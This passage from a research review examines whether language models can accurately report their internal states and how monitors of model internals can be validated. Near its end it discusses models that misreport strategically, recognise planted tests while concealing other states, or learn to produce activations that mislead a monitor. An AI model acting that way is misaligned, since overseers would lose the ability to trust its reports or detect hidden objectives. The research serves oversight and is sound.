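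Singh and colleagues first re-examined a study by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B read sentences labelled according to its own hidden states and then had to label new ones. The labels came from a classifier trained to recognise wrongdoing from those hidden states, and many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. Singh and colleagues trained a new classifier on shuffled labels, so its labels still depended on the hidden states but not on wrongdoing. The model then did little better than always guessing the more common label, so it had probably been judging the sentences rather than its own states.

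They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Models had to predict, by choosing one of three answers, how strongly they would hold to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48 percent. A simple classifier that received only the embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma.

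Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without an injection. But an injected model is also in an unusual state, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it detected the injection or only that its state was unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this with a "gaslight" prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without intervening on its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported the gaslight prompts as injections. They still couldn't tell the two apart when the researchers added an answer option for manipulated text.

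A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the control trials. The same model can give almost no false alarms when nothing unusual happens and many when the prompt is strange. A prompt about an obsession does change a model's internal states, so its reports may be right that something is unusual and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real self-monitor might not be able to identify where a state came from.

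They also argue that even privileged access would not be enough, because a model could have it without representing its own processing. It could get such access through the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggested, in which a model runs the task internally and reads off the answer.

Singh and colleagues compare these self-reports with judging whether a review is positive. The model also uses its hidden states to make that judgment, but nobody would say it was describing them. The researchers also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything as a state of the model.

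For an engineer, such a rule might be good enough. But it would miss an injection that left the state's size unchanged, and it would wrongly flag an ordinary input that produced a very large state. Singh and colleagues propose testing such cases. They also expect a real monitor to respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the model to use its signal, for instance to express less confidence.

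### The components that decide what the model reports

Singh and colleagues asked for evidence about the mechanism behind the reports, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) provided some in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only its first output token, so it couldn't use its earlier output as evidence.

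They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each transformer layer has several heads, which bring in information from other tokens. In each model, they found a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they called gate heads, whose outputs affected whether the model reported a change. Copying the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report a position more often. For a similar set of heads, restoring their normal outputs during an injection made the model answer "none" more often.

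One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, helped determine which position the model reported. In the most direct test, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The last two columns show how often the model named each word.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one | Named the gate heads' word | Named the router heads' word |
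|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

When the researchers kept the gate heads' outputs normal, giving the router heads an injected position did not fully restore the reports. The model can therefore contain information about the position even when it answers that nothing happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which signs of an injection suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no.

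These interventions are stronger evidence of grounding than a match between states and reports, because they identify part of the causal route. They also count against the idea that the models find the position using only the size of the change. Random injections of the same size did not enable the models to find it. The concepts that the models located well differed from the others more in how closely the changes they caused matched what the gate heads respond to than in the size of those changes.

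The reports were still far from dependable. The researchers had selected the concepts that were easiest to locate, yet Llama gave false alarms in 37 percent of normal trials. The rate rose to 87 percent in a version that used randomly ordered digits as labels.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an odd internal state is a form of introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state. The disagreement is partly about words. An alarm combined with a pointer to the affected word would behave in the same way, and no one has shown that either set of heads represents a state as a state. If the gaslight prompts also activated the gate heads, those heads would probably be responding to oddness in general.

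*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that identifying an altered sentence may be a simple task. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B, a base model, nine sentences, added a direction to its activations on one of them, and asked which one they had altered. It was right 89.6 percent of the time. A separate linear classifier that read the model's hidden state as it answered was right 99.1 percent of the time. This is a rare direct comparison of a self-report with a separate monitor, but the classifier had learned from 288 labeled examples, while the model received none.

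Early in training, the classifier could already find the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, but the model was still guessing. Later training therefore mainly improved the model's access to information that the classifier could already read. Even before any training, the classifier found it 37.2 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. The architecture itself carries traces of a large disturbance forward, so a model's ability to report such a disturbance doesn't show that it can describe its ordinary processing.

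### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about something closer to ordinary processing. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total

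U = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i, adjusted to a common scale, and wᵢ is its weight. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he would generally prefer a small flat with high ceilings. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

The researchers used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

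A second round of training gave the models the correct weights for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75. They also rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70 for new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

The models seem to have gained better access to their preferences rather than changed them to fit their reports. Plunkett and colleagues compared the new reports with choices the models had made before the second round of training, so the standard stayed fixed. But the second round could have changed how the models choose, in which case a report could match the old preferences better than the current ones. Measuring the choices again after that round would show whether they had changed.

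The models may also not have observed their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to make the choices may have separately taught the models to state the matching weights. The reports would then be accurate without being grounded in the process that makes the choice. An overseer also doesn't need the model's report to learn the weights and can estimate them from enough of its choices, as the researchers did.

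Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the mechanism in open models. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices, not on reports, yet its reports became accurate late in training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were .92 and .83.

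Between those two points, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers have produced. To test this explanation, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports became much more accurate in each case.

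In these models, the reports improved because the state moved. It seems to have moved to a place where the model's existing reporting mechanisms could access it. Training included no reporting test, so such a test can't have caused the move.

Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much the choices and the reports relied on the same trained weights. The average similarity was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This measure could eventually help an outsider check whether a report is grounded without understanding it. For now, the two groups' scores overlap too much to judge a single model.

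### Training a model to read its own activations

Some states affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed what models did and could be decoded at the point where the answer formed. The models reported these states no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. After training, a model could name such a state without error. Since the state could already be decoded, training probably improved the model's access to it.

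Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the internal state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report low-level quantities, such as one neuron's activation at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with another value and left the text unchanged, the reports for many neurons, especially in late layers, no longer matched the activation. The models had learned to predict the usual activation from other clues, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

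Their remedy was to overwrite the activation during training too, and to reward the model for reporting the new value. The training loss is

L = wL_natural + (1 − w)L_replaced + βL_change

L_natural is the error in reporting ordinary activations, L_replaced is the error in reporting overwritten ones, and L_change penalises changes in the model's usual predictions. The weights w and β set the balance between these terms. Training with this loss greatly improved reports of the overwritten values, mostly in the middle layers, and also improved reports of ordinary activations in unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

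A further test distinguished between training that gives a model access to its existing states and training that changes those states. Tang and colleagues trained a set of added weights, which they switched off while the model read the text and back on for the question. This left the model's original states unchanged, so training could affect only how the model reported them. With ordinary fine-tuning, reports of natural activations remained accurate, but reports of overwritten ones fell to chance. The researchers conclude that models can't report some of their natural signals unless training also changes the place where the signal occurs. One neuron's activation probably leaves a much weaker trace than a large injection.

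Geiping's October 2026 study of reports about expert networks approached the same problem differently. He calls the ability to make such reports proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are, because the reports concern physical facts about the computation that an outsider can check. Some models choose among 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess at the top-ranked expert is right less than half a percent of the time. But a model could do well by learning which expert usually handles a given word, such as "cat". To discourage this, Geiping kept a running table of the most common answer for each word and layer, and gave training examples a tenth of their usual weight when the table's answer was right.

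The models learned to report many other facts, including which word they had ranked third and how uncertain they were about the next word. They could also answer questions about the experts they had used while answering an earlier question of the same kind. They didn't learn to report how much of the total weight went to the leading expert.

Two further tests examined whether the reports depended on the actual choice of expert. When Geiping forced a model to use different experts, its reports were still more accurate than chance in most versions of the test. In the other test, two experts were almost tied, and rounding differences between two ways of running the model decided which was chosen. The models usually named one of the two, but identified the chosen one no more often than chance. The reports may depend on the state that leads to the choice rather than on the choice itself.

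Geiping welcomes the change in many of the correct answers during training, because the states may be becoming easier to report. But any further training tends to alter a network, and simple classifiers could read the trained models' hidden states only about as well as before. An engineer could find out how much of the change was due to self-reporting by training a second copy on the same conversations without the questions about its internal states.

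## How a monitor's report can be checked

A self-report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes, so checking one requires ruling out other ways of arriving at the right answer. This applies whether the report comes from a separate monitor or from the network itself.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The simplest of these is guessing from the base rate, as some of the betting monitors may have done. Experimenters can check for this by including enough unaltered trials and comparing how often the monitor reports an alteration in unaltered and altered trials.

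A model can also work out the answer from visible text, such as its own muddled output. Researchers can test how much of the report the text explains by giving the same text to an observer with no access to the model's states.

A report may also be a learned phrase that doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the example of a model that is fine-tuned to take risks and then describes itself as risk-seeking. The fine-tuning may have produced the preference and the description separately. If so, the model would keep describing itself as risk-seeking even if the preference disappeared. To rule this out, an experimenter needs an intervention that can produce the report only by changing the state. Nobody can guarantee that an intervention is this precise, so experimenters have to judge whether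 it could plausibly have produced the report another way.

Finally, the report may cause the state it describes. If a model announces that it will choose option B and then chooses B, the announcement may have caused the choice, because the model's earlier words are part of its input. Similarly, asking a model whether it is thinking about the sea will probably activate its representation of the sea. An engineer can avoid this by recording the state before asking about it.

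### Altering a model and asking whether anything changed

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Emilio Ferrara combined several controls in one experiment. He tested eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters on questions from twelve standard benchmarks. He altered part of a model's processing of each question, usually the hidden state at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In the main test, he asked before the model had written anything, so it could not infer the change from strange output of its own.

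Sham runs were identical except that nothing was altered. The detection score is the probability that an altered run gets a stronger report of a change than a sham run, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| What judged whether a change had occurred | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers from two ordinary models, 11,216 pairs of runs | Detection score of 0.5007 |
| Confidence stated by Qwen2.5-7B | Detection score of 0.647 |
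| Answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | All 200 correct |
| Linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16 | 95.8% correct |
| Linear probe on Mistral-7B at layer 16 | 75.0% correct |
| Linear probes on both models at layers 20 and 24 | No errors in 48 test cases |

The ordinary models' answers were useless for detecting the change. Ferrara used an equivalence test, which put an upper limit of 0.5015 on the score, because a non-significant result alone would have left open how large the real effect might be. Another 19,520 measurements on three models, including changes to attention heads and sparse autoencoder features at various depths, gave no clear sign of detection either.

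In the test of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B reported no changes in altered or sham runs. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95 percent of altered runs but also in 90 percent of sham runs, so its high rate on altered runs is weak evidence that it detected the alterations.

A model might also detect a general disruption to its processing without detecting anything specific to the part that changed. Ferrara therefore added a control that randomly perturbed the same hidden state. Earlier experimenters had usually made the random and targeted changes the same size, but a random change tends to do less damage than a meaningful one of equal size. Ferrara instead tried to match how far the two changes shifted the model's next-word probabilities. The match was close for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.231 for the random change and 0.234 for the targeted one. In Mistral-7B, the random change shifted the probabilities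 about 40 percent more than the targeted one. For the other six models, he matched only the size of the changes.

No model beat the sham condition, so there was little for the random perturbation to rule out, but its results did complicate the main finding. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38 percent of randomly perturbed runs, compared with 7 percent of runs with the targeted change and 5 percent of sham runs. Its answers therefore did differ between random perturbation and no disturbance. Ferrara takes results like this to mean that the reports respond to disruption in general. The random change was not matched for impact in this model, so it may also have interfered with how the model processed the question.

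The text-only observer was an unaltered copy of the same model, which answered the same questions about the altered one. Ferrara's design also called for a stronger model and a trained classifier as observers, but the main results use only the copy. In the main test, the copy saw only the benchmark question. Llama-3.1-8B reported changes much more often than its observer did, with an average difference of 0.50 in their scores. But Llama reported changes about as often in sham runs, so this difference isn't evidence of self-knowledge. It would count as evidence only if Llama had also reported changes more often when it was altered than in sham runs. The questions to the observer were also worded in the third person, which may have affected its answers.

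A score at chance could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect anything. To check this, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. It was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The procedure can therefore register a correct report, but these runs don't show whether it would do so for a subtle alteration, because the altered runs completely replaced the hidden state at the first three tokens with a random direction. The graded tests on the ordinary models rescaled the state instead.

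The linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, is a separate monitor. Ferrara trained each probe on 144 examples and tested it on 48. He then retrained with shuffled labels 200 times, and none of those attempts did as well. He concludes that the information is present in the activations but does not reach the model's answers, and that overseers should check a model's self-reports against its internal states.

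The comparison between probes and answers is uneven because the probes had labelled examples and the ordinary models had none. The fine-tuned model also had examples, and it made no errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training whatever produces the report than for putting it in a separate network.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence gives another reason not to rely on yes-or-no answers. The model always answered no, but its average confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham run. An overseer who recorded only the answers would have missed this difference, which was the only informative part of the report.

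### Whether the choice and the report use the same weights

A report that is only a trained phrase may come from different weights than the behaviour it describes. Atkinson and colleagues based their measure of shared weights on this idea and tested it on models that choose on behalf of fictional characters.

Researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same choices. One was added to the version of Qwen3-32B that chose well but reported badly, and the other to the later version that did both well. The model chose well with either adapter, so readers couldn't tell from its choices alone which reports to trust.

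To find out what each part of an adapter contributed to a choice, the researchers turned the adapter up in steps from off to fully on and used gradients to divide the change in the model's output among the parts. They did the same for the numbers in the report. This gave a list of contributions to the choice, d, and a list of contributions to the report, r, which they compared using the cosine similarity

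similarity = Σ dᵢrᵢ / (√Σdᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, and their contributions to the choice are 3, 4 and 0. If their contributions to the report are 4, 3 and 0, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If their contributions to the report are instead 0, 0 and 5, the similarity is 0, because the report depends entirely on a part that contributes nothing to the choice.

The averages given earlier, 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, come from this calculation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. In both groups, the report depended most on layer 38. The choice also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones it depended most on layer 49, which may be too late to affect the report.

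Contributions estimated from gradients are only approximations, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to reproduce a given share of the full adapter's effect.

The two groups' scores overlap considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a pass mark of 0.28 would admit about 2 percent of inaccurate reporters but fail about 41 percent of accurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of the accurate reporters who score low may be right for another reason, in which case their reports would not be grounded.

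The comparison also rests on only two underlying models, an earlier and a later version. Every accurate reporter was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier, so some other difference between the versions could have produced the gap. A test of 100 characters within the earlier version avoids this problem. The model's reports were slightly more accurate for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197, so similarity accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. All of these preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, and nobody knows whether the measure would work for a report about a plan or a suspicion.

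### Comparing the two designs

The two designs give an engineer different opportunities to run such checks.

| Question | Separate monitor | Self-representing network |
|---|---|---|
| Can an engineer freeze and date the monitor? | Yes, because it has its own weights | Only by saving the whole network, unless the report uses added weights |
| Can an engineer rerun it on recorded activations? | Yes, without running the target | Yes, by putting the recorded state back and running the rest of the network |
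| Can an engineer remove it without changing the task? | Yes, unless its output feeds back into the target | Yes, if the report has its own output units; otherwise it has to be tested |
| Can training move the target to fit the report? | Only if the monitor's error reaches the target | Yes, unless the engineer freezes the shared weights |
| What supplies the ground truth? | Planted states, recorded activations, correct answers or later behaviour | The same sources |
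| What happens after an update? | The monitor stays the same but may no longer fit the target | The report may change along with the task |

Recorded activations are especially useful when a report is disputed. An auditor can rerun a monitor from March on activations recorded in April and get the same report months later. The report can't have caused the activations, because they existed before it.

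The separate monitor's advantages depend on the engineer keeping it separate. In the game-playing MAPS agents, for example, the monitor's error also trained the main network. Barez and colleagues point out that the distinction between the two designs is less clear when the explainer starts as a copy of the target.

A monitor can remain useful after its target is updated. In an experiment from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers trained on four original models described the activations of twelve fine-tuned versions, each of which had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text. It still appeared at 12 to 25 percent of positions where the text was the same whichever word the model was hiding, so the text can't explain the result. But a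 monitor that still finds a secret word may have become worse at other things. Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators re-evaluate earlier findings from automated explanations of a model's internals whenever developers fine-tune that model. The same precaution makes sense for both separate monitoring networks and self-representing networks.

### The monitor needs checking too

The main objection to a separate monitor is that it adds a second unexplained network. If nobody understands how the monitor produces its reports, someone has to check it, and if the checker is another network, that network needs checking too.

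*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods in which one language model describes another's activations. On a common set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 percent with the better method, and the same when it read only the original text, without any activations.

They then fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people. When the details matched what one might guess from the names, the better method gave the person's country correctly 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, accuracy fell to 3 percent. When both the people and the details were pure fantasy, neither method got any answers right, although the target had learned the facts.

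The monitors did worse on the reverse test, in which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the describing model but not to the target. The describing model then presented those facts as the target's knowledge on 12 to 50 percent of questions, depending on the method and question type.

Natural-language autoencoders raise a different problem, because their training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a false description can contain enough information to identify an activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one such system. He used its reconstructor to turn each of two competing descriptions into an activation, then chose the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

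The judge picked the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the competing description came from a different conversation. It was right only 60.2 percent of the time when the competitor was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". That result is not clearly better than chance, given the sample of 35 and the standard error of 6.7 points. The judge also had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare the descriptions with the real activation.

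Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and he changed only claims that could be checked against the conversation. He did not test claims about what the model was planning or intending, because there was no way to tell which were true. Overseers most need a monitor for claims of this kind.

More training may not reduce the unsupported details in a monitor's descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but increased the unsupported details. A different training signal kept the gain in usefulness and slowed this increase.

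An engineer can measure a monitor's errors without understanding how it works, just as someone can test a thermometer in ice water and boiling water without knowing how it was made. This is the best reply to the objection. The engineer plants a known state in the target and checks whether the monitor reports it. The experiment with invented people used this method and exposed the faulty monitors without anyone explaining their internal workings. The regress stops because the experimenter knows the right answer from having planted the state, and doesn't need another network to interpret the target.

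The planted state has to be something the text doesn't reveal, or the test can't show whether reading the activations helps. Denamganaï points out that when the conversation already answers a question, a monitor with both the activations and the conversation can't do better on it than a monitor with only the conversation.

### Planted states and natural ones

A thermometer that is right at 0 and 100 degrees is probably right at 50, because people know how it responds to the temperatures in between. Nobody knows as much about how a planted state relates to a natural one. Ferrara acknowledges that his interventions are only indirect evidence about ordinary processing.

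A planted state may be easier to detect than a natural one if the monitor responds to anything odd, or harder if the monitor has learned from ordinary activations and the planted one is unlike any of them, as happened with the neuron reports described earlier. Ferrara also notes that networks sometimes compensate for damage to one component by changing what later components do, so even a strong intervention can have little effect on the target's output.

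Varying the strength of the planted state is one way to narrow the gap. If a monitor still detects a state that is too weak to change the target's output, it can't be relying on visible damage to that output. Ferrara designed his experiment to estimate detection at this limit, but the ordinary models' answers were so close to chance that there was no detection to estimate.

Researchers can also check a report against a state they planted through training rather than by overwriting activations. The fictional characters' preferences were planted this way, so the researchers know the intended answer, and the model uses the preferences in its normal processing. But training can also teach the model a phrase along with the preference, which is the problem Morris and Plunkett describe.

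Overwriting an activation avoids most of that risk because the weights stay the same, but it can still push the model directly towards certain words. Morris and Plunkett therefore treat a model's ability to name an injected concept as weak evidence. They originally thought this objection didn't apply to noticing an injection, but later added a note that it might. Since the two ways of planting a state have different weaknesses, a monitor that passes both kinds of test is more credible than one that passes only one.

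### Checking a single network from the inside

A self-representing network also has two advantages for checking. Its reports come from the same weights as its behaviour, so there is no second model whose own knowledge could be mistaken for the target's. There is also no separate monitor that someone could forget to retrain after an update, though the update may still make the reports less accurate.

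Atkinson and colleagues' measure works only for self-representing networks, because it relies on finding weights that serve both the choice and the report. A separate monitor shares no weights with its target, so an engineer has to establish the connection between the two by changing the activations that the monitor reads.

Researchers can also isolate the parts of a single network that produce a report. In the experiment where models had to say which of ten words had an injected concept, Zou and colleagues found that the gate heads made up about 3 to 4 percent of each model's attention heads. When they injected a concept at one word but redirected the router heads' attention to another, the models named the second word more often than any other. The researchers had chosen the heads using digits as labels, but the same heads also affected the reports when the labels were letters or number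 words.

They also ruled out visible text as an explanation, since accuracy stayed low when they put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting the concept. But reporting was the only task in the experiment, so they did not test whether the models could still do their ordinary work with these heads switched off. This is easy to establish for a monitor with no route back into the target, because switching it off cannot affect the target's work.

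Barez and colleagues recommend some checks that don't require finding the relevant components. One is to change whatever a self-report lists as important. If the report attributes the model's answer to a particular fact, replacing that fact should change the answer. They also recommend checking whether the model is more confident when its explanations are correct, and asking the same question in different words, since a model's answers often contradict each other when the wording changes.

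These checks are weaker against a model that misreports strategically, which Barez and colleagues list as one way self-explanation can fail. Such a model might recognise a planted state as a test, report it accurately, and conceal other states. If a frozen monitor runs on recorded activations, the model cannot edit the report, but it might still learn to produce activations that mislead the monitor if its training rewarded that.

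Barez and colleagues also warn that a self-report can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. The same caution applies to a separate monitor. If a monitor has found 95 of 100 planted objectives of one kind, then finding none in a model is some evidence that the model has no objective of that kind, but little evidence about whether it has objectives that nobody has managed to plant.
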